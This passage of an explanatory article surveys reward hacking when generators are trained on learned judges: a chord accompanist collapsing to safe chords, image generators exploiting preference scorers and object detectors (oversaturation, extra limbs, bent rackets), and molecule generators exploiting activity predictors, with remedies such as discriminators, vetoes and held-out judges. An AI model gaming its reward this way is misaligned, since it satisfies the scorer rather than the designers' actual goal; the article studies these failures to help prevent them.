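Repeated safe chords should now score well with the harmony judges but earn little bonus. A lovely progression that doesn't fit the melody earns the bonus but scores poorly on harmony, much like the film agent's stock sentence about parking.

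Training has 1,000 policy updates and runs in two phases:

1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once after every five. This gives it 40 updates, enough to learn roughly what the policy's chords look like.
2. After that, it trains only when the average of $R_{\text{adv}}$ over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0. Otherwise it stays frozen.

If all sequences score alike, an average of 1.0 corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. So in the second phase the discriminator learns only when it rates the policy's typical output as more likely human than not. This happened 27 times in 800 policy updates, or about once every 30.

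Between those updates, the policy trains against a frozen discriminator, which it could learn to exploit. But exploiting it raises the average bonus, and once the average passes 1.0, the discriminator starts learning again. An exploit that doesn't push the average past 1.0 doesn't trigger an update.

### Why a strong discriminator is a problem

Holding the discriminator back can improve the reward, because a discriminator can become so good that it gives all the policy's outputs the same score.

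Suppose the policy plays four accompaniments and the discriminator scores them 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their bonuses run from 0.36 to 0.92, so the most realistic one leads the least realistic by 0.56, and training makes it more common. Now suppose the discriminator trains until it identifies all four as the program's work and scores them 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. The ranking is unchanged, but the lead has shrunk to 0.003. A judge whose scores barely differ has almost no effect on a summed reward. The harmony judges again determine almost all of the difference in total reward, which pushes the policy back toward its safe chords.

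Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved a version of this for image generators, which learn from the discriminator's gradient. If the discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of a perfect one, the gradient that reaches the generator has a size below

$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, so does the gradient. They also showed how quickly a discriminator gets there. They trained a generator, froze it and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch, and the discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even when the generator's images were remarkably good.

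Choosing a chord is a discrete step, so a chord policy gets no gradient from its discriminator and the theorem doesn't apply directly. But much the same failure occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) describe it in simulated humanoids that learn to imitate human movement. They explain that a perfect discriminator leaves the policy with zero or constant rewards, while a constantly changing one makes the reward unpredictable. GAPT's schedule helps with both problems because its discriminator trains 67 times in all, so it doesn't get far ahead of the policy or change very often.

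*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) points out that a weak discriminator also hampers learning. If GAPT's discriminator had stopped training after the first phase, it would have learned to recognize only the policy's early habits.

### Results in simulation

Wu and colleagues measure harmony as the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord. For diversity they use a measure from Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022), which estimates the effective number of different items in a collection. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of items, scaled so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to one, and computes

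$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all the items are identical, and $n$ if $n$ items have nothing in common. A collection split evenly between two unrelated chord sequences would score 2, no matter how many copies of each it contained.

The program played to melodies from held-out songs, and also to a folk and pop collection called Wikifonia that had no part in its training:

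| Training | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Harmony judges and rules | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| The same plus the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator recovered most of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed. The target is the diversity of real songs, and GAPT comes close to it on both sets. More diversity isn't always better. The model that learned only by prediction (top row) is more diverse than real songs, partly because it plays so many chords that don't fit.

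The diversity gain is well outside the variation between training runs. Over three random seeds, diversity on the test songs averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. The gain also appeared with a different training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, where diversity was 26.6 with the discriminator and 16.9 without.

The harmony gain is less certain, because it averages only 0.020 and GAPT's own results varied by 0.017 from seed to seed. GAPT also plays slightly fuller chords, with 3.18 different notes on average against 3.00. A chord with more notes is more likely to contain the melody note by chance, which could explain some of the gain. A cautious reading is that the discriminator restored variety without making harmony worse.

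The diversity figures also have a weakness, because the researchers compared chord sequences using the chord encoder from one of the contrastive judges that had rewarded the policy during training. That encoder was trained to match chords to melodies, so it may miss differences that a listener would hear, or exaggerate others. Both versions of the policy were trained against it, so the bias needn't favour GAPT, but an unrelated encoder would have been a cleaner test.

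The number of notes per chord offers some independent support, because it doesn't involve the encoder. Real songs in the test set average 3.28. Without the discriminator, the program averaged 3.00, which suggests that it played plain three-note chords nearly all the time. With the discriminator, it averaged 3.18, about two-thirds of the way from 3.00 to the real songs' average.

The researchers also replaced the recorded melodies with a second trained model that improvised a melody and adapted to the chords. The collapse was worse with this partner, but adding the discriminator raised diversity from 5.7 to 12.9 and harmony from 0.540 to 0.648. The prediction-only model scored highest on both, at 18.1 and 0.650. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the melody model having learned to accommodate it, and the advantage in harmony disappeared with human partners.

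### Twelve musicians

In the live test, 12 experienced musicians each played with three anonymous systems: the prediction-only model, a retrained ReaLchords and GAPT. They played a set melody, then improvised with a change of key halfway, then improvised freely while watching the upcoming chords on a screen. After each system, they rated out of five how well the harmony matched, how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had.

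GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant (p < 0.05) for speed and control, but not for how well the harmony matched. In the recordings of these sessions, GAPT scored 11.8 for diversity and ReaLchords scored 9.8. Their harmony scores were almost identical, at 0.467 and 0.462.

Twelve people is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator. ReaLchords also differed from GAPT in training on one dataset instead of three and lacking a small bonus for keeping its choices random. The musicians never played with the version of GAPT that lacks only the discriminator, but in simulation on the test songs, that version scored about the same as ReaLchords (0.476 and 20.8, against 0.484 and 21.0). The extra data and the bonus seem to have made little difference in simulation, so the discriminator is the most likely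 reason for the musicians' preference.

### Changing the weights

Equal weights were a choice, and Wu and colleagues tested some alternatives. These are the results on the test songs:

| Change to the reward | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Harmony judges doubled | 0.494 | 26.7 |
| Rules doubled | 0.475 | 25.7 |
| Discriminator doubled | 0.456 | 26.3 |
| All rules removed | no meaningful score | no meaningful score |
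| Only the validity rule kept | 0.488 | 25.1 |

Doubling the weight on the harmony judges changed almost nothing. Doubling the discriminator's weight had the largest effect of the three, and it left harmony lower than in the version with no discriminator. It also didn't increase diversity, because the discriminator rewards chords that resemble the dataset's, and once the policy is about as varied as the dataset, more variety earns no extra reward. A progression can sound human without fitting the melody, so giving the discriminator more weight reduces the relative penalty for ignoring the melody.

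In the program's notation, a chord has to begin with a symbol that starts it, followed by symbols that hold it. Without the rules, the policy stopped following this pattern. The learned judges kept rewarding its output, even though it was too garbled for the harmony and diversity measures to be meaningful.

It is easy to explain why the harmony judges would score the garbled sequences well, because they had trained only on well-formed sequences, whether rightly or wrongly paired. The discriminator is harder to explain, because it trains on the policy's own output and no song in the dataset breaks the pattern. It may also have scored the garbled sequences well, which would make them a shared blind spot. Or it may have scored them badly but been outweighed by the other judges, since it can only withhold a bonus. The paper reports only the outcome, not each judge's scores. ReaLchords had produced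 similar nonsense, such as a symbol for holding a chord before any chord had started, when Wu and colleagues trained it on the learned judges without a KL penalty.

A few lines of code can check validity exactly, so there is no need for a learned judge to do it. Restoring only the validity rule brought harmony to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1, both within about one standard deviation of the full version's results. The other three rules therefore made little measurable difference on the test songs. They may matter more for unfamiliar music. On Wikifonia, diversity was 10.4 with the validity rule alone and 11.3 with all four, a gap about three times the standard deviation between seeds.

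### Giving the discriminator the melody

Giving the discriminator the melody as well, so that it could check realism and fit at once, made the results worse. On the test songs, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.467 and diversity from 26.6 to 23.5, and both fell on Wikifonia too. Test-song diversity was still above the 20.8 of the version with no discriminator, but harmony was below that version's 0.476.

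Wu and colleagues suggest that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords from the training set. It could then easily tell real songs from the policy's playing without learning anything general about what makes chords sound natural. This is plausible for a dataset of some 23,000 songs, but they didn't test it.

The same design works in *LiveBand* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026), a program that generates live audio to accompany a band. Its discriminator judges the new part together with the rest of the music. LiveBand has no separate harmony judge, so a discriminator that judged the new part alone would not reward it for fitting in with the band. LiveBand outperformed earlier systems at matching the beat and fitting in with the other instruments. During training, a penalty on the discriminator is strengthened whenever its lead grows too large, which keeps the lead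 near a fixed target and lets the discriminator continue learning throughout.

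## Image generators trained on several learned judges

Adding a discriminator helped the music accompanist because it rewarded variety, which the harmony judges did not measure. Designers of image generators can choose from many more judges, which score beauty, popularity or agreement with the prompt. But in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that most of these judges fail to detect distorted or duplicated objects. They trained one generator with four different rewards, and every version drew such objects.

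### One generator, four rewards

The generator was Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that makes images from written prompts. The team trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of these rewards:

- HPS (Human Preference Score), a reward model trained on people's choices between images. It is a version of CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks the image for the things the prompt names.
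- ORM (outcome reward model), a language model that accepts images and estimates the probability that a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

The HPS run produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and eventually images so saturated that they looked unreal. It also got worse at including the right objects, and its measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The detector and ORM runs instead moved towards plain scenes with the requested object in the middle, which suit a detector because an object is easiest to find when nothing else is in the picture.

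These are different kinds of failure. HPS scores saturated colour too highly, which is an error in one judge. The detector may correctly detect the cow, and the fault is in a reward that depends on nothing else.

Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains on both, but the colours were still oversaturated. Hong and colleagues think the HPS score continued to dominate training. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a different generator, trained on the sum of HPS, CLIP and two other preference judges. With equal weights, 83% of the images scored higher on HPS than the original generator's, but only 47% to 52% scored higher on each of the other three judges. When HPS had a quarter of the weight of the two other preference judges, 80% of the images still scored higher on HPS.

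All four runs by Hong and colleagues also produced structurally wrong images. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had extra limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with a bear's head.

### Testing the judges on flawed images

To test whether existing judges penalise such faults, the team assembled 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair came from the same prompt, and people had labelled one clean and the other flawed. A judge received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would score 50%.

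| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Aesthetic Score (beauty) | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO (objects) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM (text match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
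| UnifiedReward (quality and text match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

A judge that picked at random on 202 pairs would usually score between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA are therefore no better than chance at this task, and Aesthetic Score and MANIQA are worse.

The detector and ORM fail differently, in that they gave both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four. The detector finds a racket whether or not it is bent, and when the scores are tied, straightening the racket earns the generator no extra reward.

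This is a measured example of a shared blind spot. In the combined run, one judge performs close to chance on distorted objects and the other usually adds no useful signal, so reweighting them wouldn't help much. The problem is milder than with the film agent's template, which beat the good review on both scores, because a distorted image often only ties with an undistorted one.

That leaves some doubt about whether training caused the distortions, which Hong and colleagues call reward hacking, or merely failed to remove them. On a benchmark where OpenAI's GPT-4o scores realism, the smaller version of Janus-Pro, with about one billion parameters, started at 0.355 and finished all four runs higher, between 0.410 and 0.481, which suggests that training failed to remove the distortions rather than caused them. The seven-billion-parameter version fits the definition of reward hacking better,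 because its realism score fell from 0.547 to 0.475 in the HPS run and to 0.517 in the detector run. The score also reflects colour and lighting, so it doesn't show how many of the lost points came from bent rackets.

### A judge built to find distortions

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, a judge for the missing quality. It uses an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. They optimised the question put to the model and left its parameters unchanged.

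They began with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and about 200 images labelled as clean or flawed. In each round, an automatic procedure found images that the model had misclassified, used them to criticise the wording, and generated new versions of the question. It kept the versions that gave the correct labels the highest probability. The final question asks about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic style. The score is the probability of the answer "no":

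$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward ranked the clean image higher 161 times, tied twice and got 39 wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. The paper doesn't state whether these pairs were separate from the images used to develop the question. If they overlap, 80% overstates ArtifactReward's accuracy on new images.

The team added ArtifactReward to each reward and trained the small Janus-Pro again:

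| Other judges in the reward | Realism without it | Realism with it | Aesthetic score without it | Aesthetic score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.6115 | 0.5470 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.4395 | 0.5065 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5060 | 0.5095 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5960 | 0.5210 |

In the combined run, realism rose by 0.096, consistency with the prompt rose slightly, from 0.3185 to 0.3335, and the aesthetic score fell by 0.075. Hong and colleagues regard the aesthetic loss as an expected result of less exaggerated colour. The table supports this view, because the aesthetic score fell only where HPS was part of the reward. The lower score may not mean the images look worse, since GPT-4o gave the highest aesthetic score in the table to the HPS run, whose images the team considers oversaturated.

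GPT-4o produced every number in that table, and trained models also produced the scores on the two other benchmarks the team used. No people compared the finished generators, so the evidence that ArtifactReward works depends on other learned judges not having the same blind spot.

*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that interpret images on flaws that are obvious to people. Human raters noticed every one. GPT-5.4 reported a flaw in only 4.6% of the flawed images. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 99.4%, but it also reported flaws in about half of a set of ordinary photographs. Gemini correctly answered all four questions about a flaw, including where it was and what was wrong, for just 53% of the flawed images. The test didn't include GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

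A judge that does poorly on that test may still be useful, because ArtifactReward needs only a ranking, and a model can answer "no flaw" to both images in a pair while giving the clean one a higher probability of being flawless. GPT-4o may also have responded to more than colour. The detector run had no problem with oversaturation, yet its realism rose by 0.145 when the team added ArtifactReward, more than in any of the other three runs.

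The results for the larger generator are more mixed. In the combined run, its realism score rose from 0.570 to 0.647, but its score for clarity, authenticity and beauty on another benchmark fell from 0.4615 to 0.4558.

### Why tiny score differences can ruin a generator

Training on HPS can damage images much faster than it did in Hong and colleagues' run. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a version of the same judge. The reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at about step 160, with severe oversaturation. That isn't directly comparable with step 1,200 in Hong and colleagues' run, because a step involves different amounts of training in the two experiments. With UnifiedReward as the judge, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style.

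Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the way GRPO calculates each image's advantage, by dividing the difference between the image's score and the group average by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283. Their average is 0.2815 and their standard deviation is 0.0011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images that scored 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 would get the same advantages. A difference that may be noise therefore affects training as much as one a hundred times larger. Wang and colleagues call this an *illusory advantage*. They found that HPSv2's scores within a group were closer together than UnifiedReward's, which they think explains why training on HPSv2 collapsed sooner.

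Some of the tiny differences may come from the training procedure. Generators like FLUX turn random noise into a picture in stages, and reinforcement learning adds extra randomness to produce varied images for comparison. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which too much of this randomness leaves specks of noise that reward models may score as fine texture.

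A summed reward can also amplify noise if the designer normalises each judge's scores separately within a group, as GDPO does. Dividing by a small spread inflates the noise of a judge whose scores barely differ between images, which gives that judge as much influence as one whose scores differ clearly.

Pref-GRPO addresses this by having a second model compare every pair of images in a group of eight and pick the better one. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that this spreads the rewards out, from near 0 for the worst image to near 1 for the best.

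But spreading the rewards out can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. If the four images above have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With win rates, though, an image gains nothing extra by beating the runner-up by a huge margin. A model that compares two images directly may also rank them more reliably than one that scores each image alone.

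In one experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge but converted its scores into win rates, and the drift towards dark images became much weaker. The conversion raised the result on their benchmark for following prompts only from 63.6 to 64.3, while switching to the pairwise judge raised it to 69.5. So the conversion reduced the visible drift, but most of the measured improvement came with the new judge.

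They also tried adding CLIP's score to HPSv2's, which reduced the oversaturation without eliminating it. A held-out judge is a poor check if it shares a bias towards strong colour with the judge in the reward. PickScore (another preference model), ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor all rated the generator trained on HPSv2 above the original FLUX.1-dev, even though its images tended to be oversaturated and its score for following prompts had fallen from 61.3 to 58.8.

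### Training the judge against reference images

Another approach is to change the judge when the generator starts to exploit it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Image as Its Own Reward* with Adv-GRPO, which turns a preference judge into a discriminator. They noticed that existing judges gave low scores to many high-quality images, so they used such images as examples of what should score well.

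The generator is Stable Diffusion 3, and the preference judge is PickScore. For each prompt, the team made eight reference images with a different generator, Qwen-Image. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The generator trains on PickScore's ratings with GRPO, as usual.
2. If the generator's images score higher on average than the reference images, PickScore itself trains to rate the references higher and the generator's images lower. This adjusts only the last two layers of the part that processes images.

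The second step treats a high score as a warning, because a judge that scores a mediocre generator's images above good reference images has probably made a mistake. The music accompanist's discriminator resumes training on a similar signal, but its threshold is a fixed average reward rather than a comparison with reference scores.

The generator trained with Adv-GRPO had a PickScore of 22.78, about the same as the 22.82 for one trained by the standard method, Flow-GRPO. The original Stable Diffusion 3 scored 21.70. People still preferred the Adv-GRPO images to the Flow-GRPO images for quality 70.0% of the time, so two generators can earn nearly the same reward with noticeably different pictures. With a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO scored only 21.84, barely above the original.

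Mao and colleagues also used a reward for legible text, which checks the words in an image with text-recognition software. Because this reward is a fixed rule that can't be retrained, they replaced adversarial training with an ordinary weighted sum of text accuracy and similarity to a reference image. People preferred the resulting images to Flow-GRPO's for aesthetics 85.3% of the time. This is a good result for summed rewards, but it doesn't test adversarial training. A sum of PickScore and text accuracy did less well. It reached the same 0.91 for text but left PickScore at 21.60, slightly below where it started.

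The human study used 12 expert raters. The paper's main text counts 12,000 judgements, but the appendix describes three raters per question and 300 judgements. The large differences the study found probably hold up either way, but their margin of error is hard to estimate.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that retraining leaves some of the original biases in place. Compared with Stable Diffusion 3 before this training, the version trained on PickScore won on aesthetics 72.6% of the time but tended to lose on image quality, and the version trained to produce legible text lost some aesthetic appeal. According to the appendix, the generator's images outscored the reference images throughout training. If those scores came from the judge as it was being retrained, the retraining did not remove what the team itself considers a warning sign.

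To avoid PickScore's biases, they built a second discriminator on DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. (It is a different model from the detector Grounding DINO.) They froze the network and trained only a small classifier $h$ on top, which scores the whole image and also a random sample of $n$ patches:

$$R(x) = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{whole}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h(f_j)$$

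Here $f_{\text{whole}}$ describes the whole image and each $f_j$ describes one patch. The patches matter for detecting distorted objects, because a bent racket can be a small part of a picture that otherwise looks fine. This discriminator trains for ten steps for every step of the generator, so it could learn too quickly and give all the generator's images nearly the same score. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may help, because it enlarges small differences between the scores.

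People preferred the resulting generator to the original Stable Diffusion 3 for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and it also won on quality and agreement with the prompt. It won on quality 93.5% of the time against the generator that Flow-GRPO had trained on PickScore.

A discriminator like this is only as good as its reference images, which came from another generator, Qwen-Image. Any distortion that Qwen-Image often draws therefore counts as correct. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references instead, the generator drew in an anime style. This is useful if the designer wants anime, but the reward also favors any habit in the references that the designer hasn't noticed.

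### Whether a new judge removes a blind spot or moves it

Replacing one preference judge with a newer one has mostly exchanged one set of blind spots for another. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator for 500 steps on HPSv3, a later model in the same series as HPSv2, and then asked it for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added an unrequested person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a generator trained on a judge of quite a different design also added unrequested people and drifted towards anime. As training went on, the score from a held-out judge, PickScore, levelled off or fell.

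Removing a judge can also help. Ba and colleagues drop a weaker judge from the reward when GPT-4o detects early signs of collapse in the images. They also set a separate target for each prompt, based on the best scores among 50 sample images. Human raters preferred their images to those from training on a four-judge sum 80% of the time, but to those from training on a single strong judge only 61% of the time. This indirectly suggests that the weaker judges in the sum did more harm than good.

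The most detailed record of what happens as judges accumulate comes from Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained FLUX.2-dev with a preference judge based on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare the outputs of anonymous models. Then they added judges one at a time and looked at what went wrong. The win rates below are against the untrained generator, with Gemini 3.5 Flash choosing the better image:

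| Judges in the reward | Win rate | Fault that the team saw |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.507 | Generic decoration, missing content |
| The same plus a checklist of requested content | 0.589 | Extra objects |
| The same plus a check for unrequested content | 0.605 | Backgrounds flattened to white |
| The same, with that check only on prompts that want strict adherence | 0.642 | Garbled text, unwanted photorealism |

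The checklist led the generator to add the extra objects. When one prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, where it was easier to recognise. The check for unrequested content discouraged such additions, but it also led the generator to leave out harmless background detail. Each change exposed or created another fault, but the win rate rose every time, so the new blind spots were on the whole less harmful than the old ones.

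Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the best generator so far and built detectors for the two faults in the last row. Simply adding the detectors' verdicts to the sum cut the win rate to 0.526. With PickScore as the preference judge, the win rate fell to 0.419, which is worse than not training.

They got better results by using the detectors as a veto. If $z$ is an image's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the preference judge contributes

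$$z - v\max(z, 0).$$

A faulty image loses any positive preference score and a clean one gets no bonus, so the generator can't make up for a bad picture with points from the detectors. This brought the win rate back to 0.635, or 0.571 with PickScore. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the sum and didn't try a veto, which might suit it better.

Even with the veto, the overall win rate was no higher than the 0.642 achieved without detectors. The new generator was better at rendering text and following prompts, but worse at composition and style. It clearly lost to the untrained generator on 234 of 1,000 prompts, while the earlier version had lost on 204. Only 92 prompts were on both lists, so the detectors had fixed many of the old failures and caused about as many new ones.

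Because the two versions failed on different prompts, Ban and colleagues averaged their parameters, which raised the win rate to 0.660. A model judged these comparisons, and each reward had only one training run. People on Arena also rated some of the generators without knowing which was which. The original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133, the version without detectors scored 1,190 and the averaged version scored 1,202, each with a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The averaged version's 69-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The team didn't submit the version with the veto before averaging, so the human ratings don't show whether the detectors alone made the images better.

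## Molecule and crystal generators scored by property predictors

Researchers can measure whether a molecule blocks a protein or a crystal is stable, whereas people ultimately judge whether an image generator has improved. These measurements take too long to make at every training step, so designers reward generators for predicted properties instead. The predictors have blind spots, like any other learned judge.

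### ORGAN and its two extremes

Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2017), in *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models*, trained a generator that writes molecules as text. In its notation, SMILES, C stands for a carbon atom and N for a nitrogen atom, and the reader fills in the hydrogens. The reward for a molecule $y$ is

$$R(y) = \lambda D(y) + (1-\lambda)\,O(y).$$

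$D$ is the score from a discriminator that trains alongside the generator. $O$ is a score between 0 and 1 for a chemical objective, such as solubility, ease of synthesis or resemblance to known drugs. A chemistry program computes $O$ from fixed formulas, so only the discriminator is a learned judge. The team also divided the reward for a repeated molecule by the number of copies.

With $\lambda = 1$, the generator only imitates. Its average solubility score was 0.31, compared with 0.30 for a generator trained without reinforcement learning. With $\lambda = 0$, the score reached 0.78, but the generator wrote strings like "N" and "CCCCCC". With $\lambda = 0.5$, it scored 0.55 and wrote more complex molecules.

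"N" is ammonia, which does dissolve in water, so the solubility formula was right, but the reward left out everything else a drug needs. "CCCCCC" is hexane, which barely dissolves, so the formula itself was wrong. The discriminator helped in both cases because neither molecule looks much like the training data.

The discriminator didn't always help. When the objective was drug-likeness, dropping it raised the score from 0.52 to 0.57 and measured diversity from 0.55 to 0.80, although a variant with a different kind of discriminator beat both. The diversity measure is also somewhat suspect, because in the solubility runs it was 0.75 without the discriminator and 0.76 with it, even though looking at the molecules revealed a difference.

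### Holding back a judge to catch exploitation

No formula gives a molecule's activity against a protein, so predictors of activity learn from laboratory results. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, devised a test of whether generators exploit such predictors:

1. Split the laboratory data for one protein into two halves with equal shares of active molecules.
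2. Train a classifier on the first half and use its score as the reward.
3. Train two held-out judges, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half.
4. Run the generator and track all three scores.

Each classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that predict "active". All three scores should rise together if the generator finds molecules that really are active. If only the reward rises, the generator has found something specific to one classifier or its data. The reward has only one component, so badly chosen weights can't explain the gap.

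Renz and colleagues ran three search algorithms ten times each on three proteins. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, the reward rose faster than both held-out scores for every combination of algorithm and protein. The gap was larger for the judge trained on the other half of the data. That judge's score sometimes stalled or fell while the reward kept climbing. Many high-scoring molecules also contained reactive groups or chains that nobody could make. The researchers concluded that the generators were exploiting biases of the particular classifier and, more so, of its training data. They advised stopping when the held-out scores level off.

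### The gap before any optimisation

That conclusion assumes that the three classifiers agreed to begin with, but Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) found in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that they didn't. The team set aside a tenth of the data, added close variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and scored them all without running any generator. Among the molecules that the reward classifier scored highest, its score differed by about 0.3 from that of the classifier trained on the other half.

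For the protein EGFR, the top molecules scored 0.5 to 0.6 with the first classifier and below 0.2 with the second. Only 40 of the dataset's 842 molecules are active, so each half of the data provided about 18 active molecules for training. The disagreement isn't surprising with so few examples.

Langevin and colleagues then calculated what the held-out scores should look like if the generators did nothing worse than pick molecules the first classifier liked. If $P_t(s)$ is the distribution of rewards at step $t$, the expected distribution of a held-out score $h$ is

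$$P_t(h) = \sum_s P(h \mid s)\,P_t(s),$$

where $P(h \mid s)$ comes from the molecules that no generator had touched. When they reran the experiment, the held-out scores never fell below the 95% range that this predicts.

They also built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed before generation began. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. In the other, they used forests with more trees and required at least three training molecules at the end of every branch, which makes it harder to memorise single examples. In both tasks, the generators raised all three scores together, with no major gap between them.

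This is good evidence that much of the original gap came from the predictors, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the generators. The 95% ranges are wide, and the method covers only rewards that some untouched molecule reaches, up to about 0.6 for EGFR. In the two new tasks, the team also started the generators from molecules like the classifiers' training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a broad chemical database, so some of the improvement may come from searching closer to the training data. Langevin and colleagues accept that generators may still exploit biases.

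The dispute matters to a designer because the remedies differ. If the search causes the failure, the designer should keep a held-out judge and stop early. If the predictor already scores its top molecules too high, stopping early doesn't help, and top scorers picked from a catalogue would also do worse than predicted. In that case, the designer should compare classifiers on held-out molecules before training a generator, and get better data if they disagree. When there are only 40 active molecules, holding back half of the data also weakens the judge in the reward.

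The two readings differ less than they seem to, because under either one, a generator will produce more of whatever its classifier overrates.

### What a held-out judge misses

Even in the tasks where all the scores rose, one of the generators produced molecules with strings of nitrogen-rich rings and long chains of sulphur bonds that no drug chemist would want. The classifiers were trained only to predict activity, using similar data and the same description of each molecule, so their agreement was little evidence that the molecules would make good drugs.

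Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami analyse this problem theoretically. When the same predictor is used to train and evaluate a generator, the estimate of the generator's performance can be biased in two ways, by reusing the same data and by using a predictor of the wrong form. Evaluating with a second predictor of the same type, trained on fresh data, deals with the first bias but may well leave the second.

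Recent work often changes the type of predictor but keeps the training data. Lawrence, Vani and colleagues (2026), in *PairIT*, select molecules with a random forest and report final scores from a quite different model trained on the same data. *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (2026) rescores its molecules with two other kinds of predictor, also trained on the same data, and its generator still ranks first. That result is useful, but Renz and colleagues found their larger gap when they changed the data.

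In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (2023), Gendreau, Turk and colleagues used a neural network as a simulated laboratory that returns a "true" value for any molecule. They trained predictors on a small sample of those values and optimised molecules against the predictors. Even when the predictors performed excellently on standard tests, many of the selected molecules were false positives.

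Another approach is to pay only for molecules that the predictors have some business judging. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, designed EGFR inhibitors with three predictors, for activity, metabolic stability and ability to cross membranes. Their reward is

$$R(y) = \begin{cases}\left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \ge \rho_i \text{ for every } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

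where $v_i$ is the desirability of predicted property $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $s_i$ is the molecule's similarity to the nearest example in that predictor's training data. The product works like the film agent's sum of logarithms. The similarity test works more like a fence, and a molecule outside any one predictor's fence earns nothing.

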